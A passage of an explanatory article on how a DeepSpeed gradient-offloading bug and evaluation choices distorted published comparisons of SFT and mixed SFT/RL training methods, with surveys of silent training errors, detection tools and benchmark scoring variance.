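### How DeepSpeed dropped most of each batch

DeepSpeed splits the work among GPUs with a system called ZeRO. Stage 1 divides Adam's running averages among the GPUs, and stage 2 also divides the gradients. Users can also offload the optimizer, which moves the averages and the fp32 copy of the weights to CPU memory. These take 12 bytes per weight, or 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. The CPU then runs the optimizer step, so the gradients have to reach it first.

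Suppose each GPU processes eight micro-batches per update. DeepSpeed should copy the gradients from the first backward pass into a buffer in CPU memory and add the gradients from each of the other seven passes to it. Adam should then use the total to update the weights. According to *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, DeepSpeed's note on the eventual fix, the faulty code copied only the first micro-batch's gradients. The GPUs still computed gradients for the other seven, but these never reached the optimizer.

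The bug entered the library in September 2024 with DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a change meant to fix an older bug. The earlier code numbered the micro-batches to decide when to copy gradients and when to add them. With four micro-batches, the numbers ran from 1 to 4 in the first update and from 0 to 3 in every later one, so the code copied gradients at the wrong times. The change made the numbering consistent and rewrote the condition for copying, but the new condition ignored every micro-batch after number 0. Someone pointed this out in a comment on the change, but the bug remained for about a year and a half.

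The bug affected runs that used ZeRO stage 1 or 2, offloaded the optimizer, and had more than one micro-batch per update. Runs in TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory could meet all of these conditions, but verl does not run on DeepSpeed.

The SFT baseline in LUFFY (2025) met all three conditions. The paper's code repository has instructions for training the baseline in OpenRLHF with ZeRO stage 2, an offloaded optimizer, a total batch size of 64 and a micro-batch size of one on eight GPUs. Each GPU therefore processed eight micro-batches per batch, and 56 of the 64 solutions in every batch had no effect on the weights.

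The recipe ran for three epochs, but only one in eight solutions contributed to an update in each epoch, so the model learned from the equivalent of three-eighths of an epoch. If the code reshuffled the data between epochs, only about a third of the solutions ever contributed to an update (1 − (7/8)³ = 0.33).

### Why training looked normal

The gradient of one micro-batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient of the whole batch, so following it still lowers the loss. DeepSpeed also still computed the loss for every micro-batch, including those whose gradients it dropped, so the logged loss curve looked plausible.

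The gradient was too small, but Adam largely hides that. With $K$ micro-batches, where $g_k$ is the gradient of micro-batch $k$, the correct and faulty gradients are

$$g_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k, \qquad g_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{K}\,g_1.$$

If all $K$ micro-batches had the same gradient, the faulty gradient would be $K$ times too small. If their gradients pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel in the correct sum, and the faulty gradient would be about $\sqrt{K}$ times too small. For eight micro-batches, the norm is therefore between about an eighth and a third of its proper value. Adam divides out a constant factor like this, so the weights still moved by normal amounts, whereas plain gradient descent would have slowed down visibly.

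The norm appears in training logs, but only someone who knows what it should be would find a low value suspicious. The problem was also hard to notice from the final score, because a model that improves from 19.0 to 44.1 looks like a success. Researchers comparing that model with a new method had little reason to ask whether it should have reached 54.

### Separating the two bugs

The other bug was in OpenRLHF itself, which averaged the SFT loss on each GPU and then averaged those results. Both bugs can affect the same run, so Limozin and colleagues had to separate their effects.

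The team identified the optimizer bug from the gradient norm. They ran the same SFT in verl and in OpenRLHF, where they tried the original offloading code, repaired offloading code and no offloading. The norm was far too low with the original code, but with the repaired code it matched both the run without offloading and the verl run. Switching off offloading was a good control because it bypasses the faulty code without changing the data, the loss or other settings.

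Limozin and colleagues found that the averaging bug made training less stable. It doesn't cause this large drop in the norm, because it doesn't discard gradients.

They then measured how much each bug lowered accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, with three seeds for each version of the software, and averaged the scores on the six benchmarks Yan and colleagues had used.

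| Software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF with the averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF with the optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| OpenRLHF with both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Fixing the optimizer added 5.1 points when the averaging was still wrong and 4.9 when it was right. Fixing the averaging added 0.8 points when the optimizer was still wrong and 0.6 when it was right. The two bugs therefore acted almost independently, and the optimizer bug caused most of the lost accuracy. The verl scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across seeds. If the OpenRLHF scores varied as little, even the 0.6-point effect is too large to be chance, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The repaired OpenRLHF also scored within 0.2 points of verl, which uses a training loop written by other people.

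The bugs may not explain all of the weakness in LUFFY's baseline. Yan and colleagues reported 44.1 for SFT, 4.2 points below the 48.3 that Limozin and colleagues measured with both bugs present. The number of micro-batches could be one reason for the gap. Limozin and colleagues had 16 GPUs. With micro-batches of one, their runs would have kept a quarter of each batch, while LUFFY's published settings kept an eighth. The two teams may also have scored their models differently.

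### Why the bugs changed the ranking

If both sides of a comparison use the same faulty code, their ranking may still be correct. Here, the mixed methods ran in verl, while most of their SFT baselines came from software built on DeepSpeed. The table shows how each of the five methods combines SFT with RL and where its SFT baseline came from.

| Method | How it combines SFT and RL | SFT baseline |
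|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | puts DeepSeek's solution among the model's own attempts | OpenRLHF, with both bugs |
| ReLIFT | alternates RL with SFT on problems the model could not solve | LLaMA-Factory, exact settings unpublished |
| SRFT | adds both losses in every batch, with weights that change during training | low learning rate |
| Prefix-RFT | gives the model the start of an expert solution to complete | copied from LUFFY |
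| HPT | uses SFT when every attempt fails, and RL otherwise | few details given |

Prefix-RFT shows how an error from a single faulty run can spread to other papers. Copying a published baseline saves computing time and seems fair because the original authors chose the settings. But if the baseline is wrong, the second paper repeats the error even if its own code has no bugs. Readers may also mistake the two papers' similar SFT scores for independent confirmation.

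The baseline that combined SFT with RL was also affected because its RL stage started from the weakened SFT model. RL had to recover the lost accuracy before it could improve on a properly trained SFT model.

Nothing suggests that any of these researchers acted in bad faith. Yan and colleagues used popular software as its developers intended and published the exact command for their baseline, so others can now check it. Limozin and colleagues could not fully check ReLIFT or HPT because neither one's complete SFT settings were public.

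### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues used verl to run the standard pipeline of SFT followed by 500 steps of RL. They also tried a short version with 50 RL steps at a learning rate five times higher. The table compares the resulting models with SRFT, the strongest of the mixed methods on mathematics in their tests. The general benchmarks are ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which mostly test science and academic knowledge.

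| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |

On mathematics, the full pipeline beats SRFT by 3.8 points. SFT alone scored 53.8 in the bug experiment, slightly above SRFT, but 52.2 in this comparison, slightly below it. On the general benchmarks, SRFT leads the corrected pipeline by 2.6 points.

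The short pipeline also used less compute. Yan and colleagues had listed lower compute use as an advantage of LUFFY, which took 59% of the GPU hours of their SFT-then-RL baseline. But Limozin and colleagues estimate that SFT with 50 RL steps needs about 55% of LUFFY's arithmetic operations and 41% of ReLIFT's. SFT takes less compute than RL because the model only processes existing solutions, whereas in RL it writes several new ones for each problem. At the start of its RL stage, the SFT model was already earning more than 80% of the possible reward on the training problems, a level that LUFFY and ReLIFT never reached.

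Part of Yan and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of SFT still holds. Their SFT model scored 24.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the properly trained one scored 24.6, while RL alone had reached 40.4. SFT on mathematical solutions therefore seems to hurt performance on this test, with or without the bugs. But the damage was easy to repair, since 50 steps of RL raised the properly trained model's score to 39.6. In the original experiments, the score was still 24.2 after SFT and RL.

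The differences were much larger for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model that starts out weaker at mathematics. These are averages over five of the benchmarks.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| LUFFY | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 17.0 |
| HPT | 21.5 |
| SFT only | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 43.7 |

Even SFT without RL beat the best mixed method by 12.4 points. Yan and colleagues had reported that LUFFY beat SFT on this model. Limozin and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of reward early in training. A model that fails nearly every problem gets almost no useful signal from its own attempts, which make up seven of every eight in a LUFFY group. SFT gives the model a correct solution for every problem. In their runs, the model trained with SFT began RL at about 60% of the possible reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT were still below 30% after 500 steps.

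### Limits of the correction

For the Llama table, Limozin and colleagues took the scores of SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT from the original papers, which used a different chat template. They ran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves, but with one seed each. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of more than 20 points, though either could change the ranking of the mixed methods.

Their RL stage also differed from the older one because it used asymmetric clipping, which lets an update raise a token's probability further than it can lower it. The bug fixes therefore account for only part of the rise from 48.2, which Yan and colleagues reported for SFT followed by RL, to 57.0. The experiment with SFT alone is clearer evidence of how much the bugs lowered scores, since only the software changed.

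These results cover mathematical reasoning in two models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Limozin and colleagues did not test programming or larger models, or whether a mixed method would help if it started from a properly trained SFT model. The mixed-policy papers hadn't tested this combination either, since they offered their methods as replacements for the two-stage pipeline. So the published comparisons can't support the claim that mixed methods beat SFT followed by RL, but mixing imitation with RL may still be useful in some other arrangement.

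The bugs were in general SFT code, so they could also have affected work on other subjects. Limozin and colleagues list seven more mixed-policy methods whose baselines are worth checking, but nobody knows how many other papers used the faulty settings. Knowing only that a paper used DeepSpeed isn't enough to tell whether it used those settings.

### Repairs and later papers

Limozin and colleagues found the bugs in DeepSpeed 0.18.9 and OpenRLHF 0.9.10 and submitted fixes to both projects. DeepSpeed 0.19.0 includes the optimizer fix. Updating the library prevents the optimizer bug in new runs but does not correct models and scores from older ones.

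Some researchers have since checked their own setups. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training multilingual models from preferences, includes an audit for both bugs. Its SFT used TRL with ZeRO stage 2 but kept the optimizer on the GPU, so the faulty code never ran. It also used a version of Transformers newer than 4.46, the release in which Hugging Face corrected the averaging. The one-paragraph audit was possible only because the team recorded its library versions and offloading settings.

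Another approach is to run all the methods in one codebase, which removes differences between codebases from the comparison. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) implemented its own method and six others, including LUFFY, ReLIFT, SRFT and HPT, in code derived from ReLIFT. A bug in the shared code would still affect the results, and could do more harm to methods that rely on the faulty part.

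Researchers still compare new methods with LUFFY's results. In October 2026, *MOER* (2026) reported an average of 45.9 for its mixed-policy method on a model with 14 billion weights, against 44.8 for LUFFY. The comparison did not include the standard pipeline of SFT followed by RL. That pipeline beat LUFFY by much more than 1.1 points on the smaller Qwen model, so MOER's lead over LUFFY is weak evidence that it improves on the standard pipeline.

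### More bugs in the same code

Developers found several related bugs in DeepSpeed in 2026. One was similar to the offloading bug and was also fixed in version 0.19.0. If users called the backward pass several times per update themselves, instead of leaving accumulation to DeepSpeed, the library kept only the last gradient when the optimizer was offloaded. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* compared the weights of a three-layer network trained with and without offloading. The largest difference was 0.002 before the fix, about twice the learning rate, and less than 0.00000001 afterwards.

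Another fault concerned the last micro-batch before each update. With one combination of settings, DeepSpeed averaged the gradients across GPUs before it had added those of the last micro-batch. Each GPU then added its own, so each part of the model learned from different examples at that point. With $W$ GPUs and $K$ micro-batches, the share of the gradient missing from the average is

$$\frac{W-1}{W}\cdot\frac{1}{K}.$$

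With two GPUs, that is 3% for 16 micro-batches and 12.5% for four, so the result depended on how the user split the batch. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* reports a test on a model with 64 million weights. After ten updates with the same data and total batch size, the two splits gave training losses of 6.896 and 6.999. Without DeepSpeed, the losses differed by 0.0002.

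A third fault affected bf16 training with ZeRO switched off. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0*, the optimizer divided every gradient by 65,536 to undo a scaling that the library had never applied. It also failed to clear the gradients between updates. Adam does not fully cancel the division because it adds $\varepsilon$ to its denominator. A gradient of 10⁻⁴ becomes 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, well below the usual $\varepsilon$ of 10⁻⁸, and the update shrinks to about 13% of its proper size.

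Later in the year, the developers fixed another accumulation error, described in DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*. It affected losses that combine two passes through the same model, one through DeepSpeed's wrapper and one directly. DeepSpeed divided only the gradient from the wrapper pass by the number of micro-batches.

Each of these bugs appears only with a particular combination of settings, which helps explain why ordinary tests missed them. ZeRO stage, number format, offloading and accumulation can be combined in many ways, and most users run only a few.

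### How common are silent errors?

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent errors, which are faults that let training continue but damage the model or waste computing time. Of these, 70 came from GitHub issues, 16 from discussion forums and two from industrial reports. User code caused 32% of the errors and the training framework caused another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware accounted for 12% each, compilers for 8% and other causes for 4%.

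These shares cover only errors that someone noticed, diagnosed and wrote up clearly, so the shares among all errors may differ. Bugs that only lower a score by a few points are probably underrepresented, because people rarely investigate a run that seems to have worked.

The best-documented case involved DeepSpeed again. In 2022 Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. DeepSpeed split the large layers among several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of the small normalization layers. A bug applied gradient clipping to these layers on the first GPU only, so copies that should have stayed identical diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the bug only after 10 days, while investigating something else.

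Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. When they merged the diverged copies, the test loss was 2.7% too high after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000. A presentation of their work adds the example of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, whose developers mistakenly applied weight decay to all of its weights.

Hardware can cause silent errors too. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs at ByteDance that sometimes return wrong results without reporting a fault. These errors often appear as the hardware ages, and they depend on the data, so a GPU can pass a general stress test and still fail on a particular training batch. ByteDance's diagnostic system therefore repeats the exact computation that went wrong, with the same inputs. It has dealt with 40 such incidents.

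### Tools that detect them

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which checks for violations of rules that should hold throughout training. In the BLOOM case, the rule is that copies of the same weights on different GPUs stay equal. Writing such rules by hand for every library would take too long, so TrainCheck infers them from records of what happens inside programs known to work, such as official PyTorch examples. It generates rules that fit the records, then identifies the conditions under which each one applies. The BLOOM rule applies only to layers that DeepSpeed copies, since the GPUs are supposed to hold different parts of the layers it splits.

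The University of Michigan's *Improving AI models automated tool detects silent errors in deep learning training* (2025) reports that TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors that researchers had reproduced, each within one training iteration. Existing methods caught only two. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries, whose developers confirmed all six and had fixed three by the time the paper appeared.

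TrainCheck learns its rules from example programs, so the bugs it can catch depend on those programs. A rule that every micro-batch must add to the stored gradient would have exposed the DeepSpeed bug at the first update. But if the example programs never combine offloading with gradient accumulation, TrainCheck may not learn that the rule applies there, and if they contain the bug, it may treat dropped gradients as normal. It also doesn't check for poor hyperparameters, so it would not have flagged the low learning rate in SRFT's baseline.

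*TTrace* (2025) presents a tool that compares a distributed run with a trusted version on a single device. It collects intermediate results from both, such as the outputs and gradients of each layer, and reports where they first differ by more than rounding error. In Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large models, it detected 11 known bugs and three new ones. Users need to change fewer than ten lines of code. The method works only if the single-device version is correct. It suits faults like the dropped micro-batches, because one device with enough memory can process a small batch without splitting or offloading anything.

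AI agents may eventually take over some of the work of finding and fixing such bugs. *BuggyMLE* (2026) inserted bugs into machine-learning programs and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to find and repair them. The agent edited fewer than half of the buggy files after SFT, and most of them after further training with RL. In one task with five bugs, it identified the last one because the program's predictions were no better than chance. The DeepSpeed bug would have been harder to find this way, since models trained with it were still far better than the model they started from.

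The unsplit-batch comparison that exposes averaging errors can also expose the DeepSpeed bug, and it needs no special tool. One copy of the model takes an optimizer step on a small, unsplit batch with the optimizer on the GPU. Another copy takes the same step with the accumulation and offloading settings planned for the real run. If the resulting weights differ by more than rounding, those settings change the training.

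## How scoring changes the result of the same trained model

Two teams can train models with identical weights and still report different accuracies, because each team uses its own evaluation software. The software puts each question into a prompt, has the model write a reply, extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. Papers often omit the details of these steps.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much evaluation choices matter by changing only the evaluation of nine published reasoning models, six with about 1.5 billion weights and three with about 7 billion. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (another mathematics competition, 40 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

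### Twenty scores for one model

They first scored each model 20 times with different scoring seeds, which are separate from the training seeds discussed earlier. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. On a 30-question test, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure can't be right for random sampling alone. If a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its attempts are independent, the average score over $K$ runs of an $M$-question test has a standard deviation of

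$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Since $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most 1/4, a single run on 30 questions has a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. In the paper's results table, the largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 7. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, since 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about that much.

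The formula also shows why averaging runs helps. Suppose a model always solves 6 of the 30 problems, never solves 18, and solves the other 6 half the time. Its average score is 30%, and the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. Averaging ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for small tests, reduces this to 1.3 points.

However, more runs don't reduce the error from the choice of test problems. For this model and 30 problems, that standard error is about 7 points, though part of it cancels when comparing two models on the same problems.

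Some published gains largely disappeared when each model was scored over ten runs. The OpenRS developers had reported that reinforcement learning improved a small DeepSeek model by 10 to 15 points on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the same released weights on AIME 2024 and got 28.7% for the DeepSeek model and 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for the three OpenRS models. The largest of these gains is less than one standard error. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same DeepSeek model, scored 37.0%, a gain of about three standard errors.

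### Temperature, hardware and the length limit

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. When Hochlehnert and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, average accuracy varied by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but a wider spread between runs. A related setting, top-p, excludes the least probable tokens from sampling, and changing it moved accuracy by up to 8 points. The papers that introduced these and similar models had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 on AIME, so their scores were hard to compare even before accounting for differences in training.

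The computer used for testing can also affect the score. Across five computing clusters, the AIME 2024 score of one OpenRS model varied by up to 8 points and that of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 6. A small rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the solution may then change too. Some of this variation is probably chance. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, five such averages would typically span about 4 points even on identical hardware.

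The effect of changing the evaluation program is less certain. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two programs, lighteval and evalchemy, with the same settings and three seeds. The small DeepSeek model scored 26.6% in both. S1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces, scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. They report that the difference is usually 1 to 2 points, and the 4.5-point gap for S1.1-7B is only four answers out of 90.

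The length limit is a more serious problem for fine-tuned models because fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning teaches a model to write long replies. If the evaluation stops a model before it reaches its final answer, the attempt counts as wrong. Published evaluations allowed from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and lowering the limit reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. A model fine-tuned on long reasoning could score below the model it started from with a 3,000-token limit and well above it with a 32,768-token limit.

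The prompt can also bias a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. Models tuned to follow instructions did best with their own chat template and an instruction written for mathematics, and they lost accuracy without a template. Some base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without a template. Using the same prompt for a base model and its fine-tuned version may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

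### Finding the answer in the text

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three rules for extracting a number from a solution and finds that they give different accuracies on the same outputs. The strict rule accepts only a number that follows four hash signs. A second rule takes the last number in the text. The loose rule looks first for phrases such as "answer is" and uses the last number only if there are none.

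Suppose a model writes, "The answer is 102. To check, 102 divided by 6 is 17." The strict rule extracts no answer, the last-number rule extracts 17, and the loose rule extracts 102. If a team then fine-tunes the model on solutions that all end with the four hash signs, the model's score under the strict rule will jump even if its arithmetic is no better. Another team using the loose rule could score the model before and after fine-tuning and find no gain.

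Answer extraction can fail on almost all of a model's replies. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program found no usable answer in 97.6% of the ARC-Challenge replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, but failed on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. The failure rate is not always lower for larger models. On GPQA, it was 21.2% for Apertus 70B and 4.9% for Apertus 8B. The failure rate is an upper limit on the accuracy lost, because some of the missed answers would have been wrong anyway.

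Tang and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. One question asked by what year Chrysler had ended its full-sized luxury model. The model under test correctly replied "1981", but then wrote another question about the oil crisis and answered that too. GPT-4.1 marked the full reply wrong, but marked it correct when given only the first paragraph. Tang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 judge only the first paragraph of each reply.

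On MultiHop-RAG, whose questions draw on several news articles, the researchers scored only the first sentence of each reply to avoid giving credit for wrong answers. One model answered FTX and mentioned Alameda Research, the correct answer, only later. A program that searched the whole reply could have marked it correct.

Both rules are sensible, but they change what the score measures. A model that never learned to stop, perhaps because its training codebase masked the end-of-sequence token, may look fine when the judge reads only the first paragraph. If the judge reads the full reply, the same model may look much worse than one trained in a codebase without the fault. Tang and colleagues copied the SQuAD score for PaST, a rival method, from the PaST paper, so the first-paragraph rule may not have applied to it.

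More elaborate checking can reduce extraction errors. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, asked the model to restate its answer whenever the parsing program met a formatting error. A second language model also judged every answer, and people reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the program. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of answers. In August 2026 MathArena replaced the program with a parser based on a language model. The new parser should handle unusual formats better, but a grading model can be inconsistent, as the Agaram team found with its judge.

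### The MMLU disagreement of 2023

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Extracting a model's answer should be easy on this test because the only possible answers are A, B, C and D.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. The leaderboard ran a program by the research group EleutherAI, while Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators. Hugging Face also tried HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. The three programs' prompts differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" came before the options, but their scoring rules differed much more.

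The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest. HELM took the model's most probable next token, whatever it was. If a model gave "Zygote" a probability of 0.3, the correct letter 0.2 and the other letters less, the original code would mark it right and HELM would mark it wrong. EleutherAI's program compared complete answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens:

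$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_{<t}).$$

When a program scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, every extra token lowers the sum, so long answers are at a disadvantage unless the program divides by their length. The wording of an answer also affects its probability, so a model that would pick the correct letter could still be marked wrong.

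| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under EleutherAI's rule than under the original rule. It led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original rule but fell behind it under EleutherAI's. The two weakest models in the table gained 7 points or more, so no constant correction could have converted one set of scores into the other.

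Hugging Face pointed out that if a team had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and scored it with EleutherAI's program, the team would have concluded that its training had gone badly wrong. EleutherAI soon updated its program to use a version of the test that matched the original, and Hugging Face began rescoring the leaderboard.

### How closely evaluations agree now

The same model can get different scores in two evaluations that use the same test. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a Gemini model that scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's paper and 65.22% in an outside evaluation, although both put five worked examples in the prompt. Many developers had not published enough of their prompts for anyone to repeat the test.

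Newer comparisons suggest that most score differences are small but a few are large. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored four published language models with its own evaluation code. Across 18 comparisons with the developers' figures, the median difference was about 2 points. Scores on two programming tests differed by about 13 points, and on one, Dream-7B fell from 57.9% to 44.5%. The developers' scripts had generated or processed the answers differently on those two tests.

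*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its scores with HELM's on 14 shared tests. It excluded four because the models ranked differently than in HELM, and the models' outputs showed that failure to follow the required format was driving the scores. On the four free-text tests it kept, the typical difference from HELM was still about 11 points. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so the ranking comparison is weak evidence.

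A larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 published results. In 181 cases, more than one organization had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. But this threshold doesn't account for chance, and single runs on AIME commonly differ by 5 points. Only 1.8% of the combinations of model and test had results from more than one party, and these may not be typical of the rest.

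IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen evaluation programs and reports differences of up to about 20 points on nominally identical tests. A median gap of 2 points is small enough for comparing a weak model with a strong one, but too large for testing whether two training codebases agree to within a point.

Results from tests of AI agents also depend on the harness, the surrounding software that controls which tools the model can use, how much context it sees and when it stops. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models on office tasks in five harnesses, with two sets of tools. The median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardized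 harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. The harness changes what the model can do as well as how its answers are graded, so the score measures the model and harness together.

### Publishing settings and outputs

When two teams report different accuracy, the easiest check is to exchange the trained weights and score both models with both evaluation programs, which requires no new training. This could show, for example, how much of the 4.2-point gap between LUFFY's published SFT baseline and Limozin and colleagues' version came from scoring.

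Readers usually have only the published details, which are often sparse. Reuel and colleagues found that 93.9% of the results they examined lacked the temperature and 95.6% lacked the length limit. Their minimum standard for ordinary tests requires only those two settings, so researchers could meet it without reporting the extraction rule, the seed or the hardware.

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common file format for evaluation results as a fuller remedy. They had found 31 reporting formats in use. Their format has fields for the settings and can also store each prompt and reply. Saved replies are especially useful because anyone can apply another extraction rule to them without rerunning the model. But saved replies don't show how the model would have replied if the prompt had been different or the length limit higher, and contributors may leave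 them out.

Hochlehnert and colleagues published their code in a container, a package that fixes the versions of all the software. They recommend choosing the best temperature for each model, which avoids penalizing a model for a poor setting. But choosing it on the test itself biases the score upward. Suppose 11 temperatures are equally good, and each score is the average of ten runs that vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 11 scores will then be about 2.5 points too high by luck. Choosing the temperature on separate problems avoids this bias.

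### Error bars and Bayesian estimates

Ordinary error bars can be misleading on small tests. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems in any of ten runs. The standard deviation of its scores was therefore zero, which wrongly implies that its ability is known exactly.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian estimate instead. It starts from the assumption that, on each question, every probability of success is equally likely, and then updates that assumption with the results. If a model solves question $i$ in $n_i$ of $N$ runs, its estimated probability of success on that question is $q_i$, and the estimated score $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ follow from

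$$q_i = \frac{n_i+1}{N+2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M^2(N+3)}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i(1-q_i).$$

The uncertainty is now never zero, but the estimate can be poor. The Qwen model got 0 of 300 attempts right, yet each $q_i$ is 1/12, so its estimated score is 8.3% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The starting assumption has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to every question, which pulls all scores toward 50%. This pull weakens with more runs.

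It also ranks models that had the same number of runs in the same order as a plain average would, as Hariri and colleagues prove. They also show how to convert $\sigma$ into an error bar for the plain average, in this case by multiplying it by $(N+2)/N$. For the Qwen model that gives 0% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which is more sensible to publish.

Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because, if both models have the same $\sigma$, their 95% intervals separate only when the scores are 3.9$\sigma$ apart, but by the paper's own formula a gap of 2.3$\sigma$ already gives 95% confidence in the order. Ranking many similar models also takes more runs than estimating one model's score. With 11 models, the order settled after an average of 44 runs on one mathematics test and 27 on another.

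These error bars measure only the randomness between runs. The original MMLU code and EleutherAI's program both compared probabilities without random sampling, so repeating either evaluation on the same machine should have given LLaMA-65B practically the same score each time, even though the two programs' scores were 15 points apart.

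## Crossing two synthetic datasets with two codebases

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on two synthetic datasets, SPA and EntiGraph, in each of two codebases. They wanted to check that their own dataset, SPA, would still beat EntiGraph in software they had not set up themselves, and it did. But their rerun of EntiGraph in its original code scored 1.72 points below the published result, a gap larger than most of the differences they were trying to measure.

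### The two datasets

Both datasets restate the same 265 articles and short books. One is "Phone Me in Central Park", a science-fiction story about Charlie, the last man on Earth. For EntiGraph, GPT-4 Turbo described how pairs and triplets of entities in each document relate. In this story, one pair might be Charlie and the Chrysler Building. Yang and colleagues argue that this rearranges knowledge rather than adding to it. If a story links A to B on one page and B to C on another, a model trained only on the story may not learn how A relates to C. EntiGraph's texts directly state links like the one between A and C.

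SPA uses seven prompts instead of entities, and each prompt supplied about a seventh of the 455 million tokens. The prompts ask for key concepts, a teacher's explanation, a mind map, implications, difficult questions with answers, a case study and a discussion between two readers. A different model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the text. On a sample of five articles, SPA's text was also less repetitive than EntiGraph's, scoring 4.4 against 6.1 on Tang and colleagues' measure of repeated four-word sequences. Since models learn facts better from varied phrasings, they could plausibly learn more from SPA than from the same number of EntiGraph tokens.

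### The two recipes

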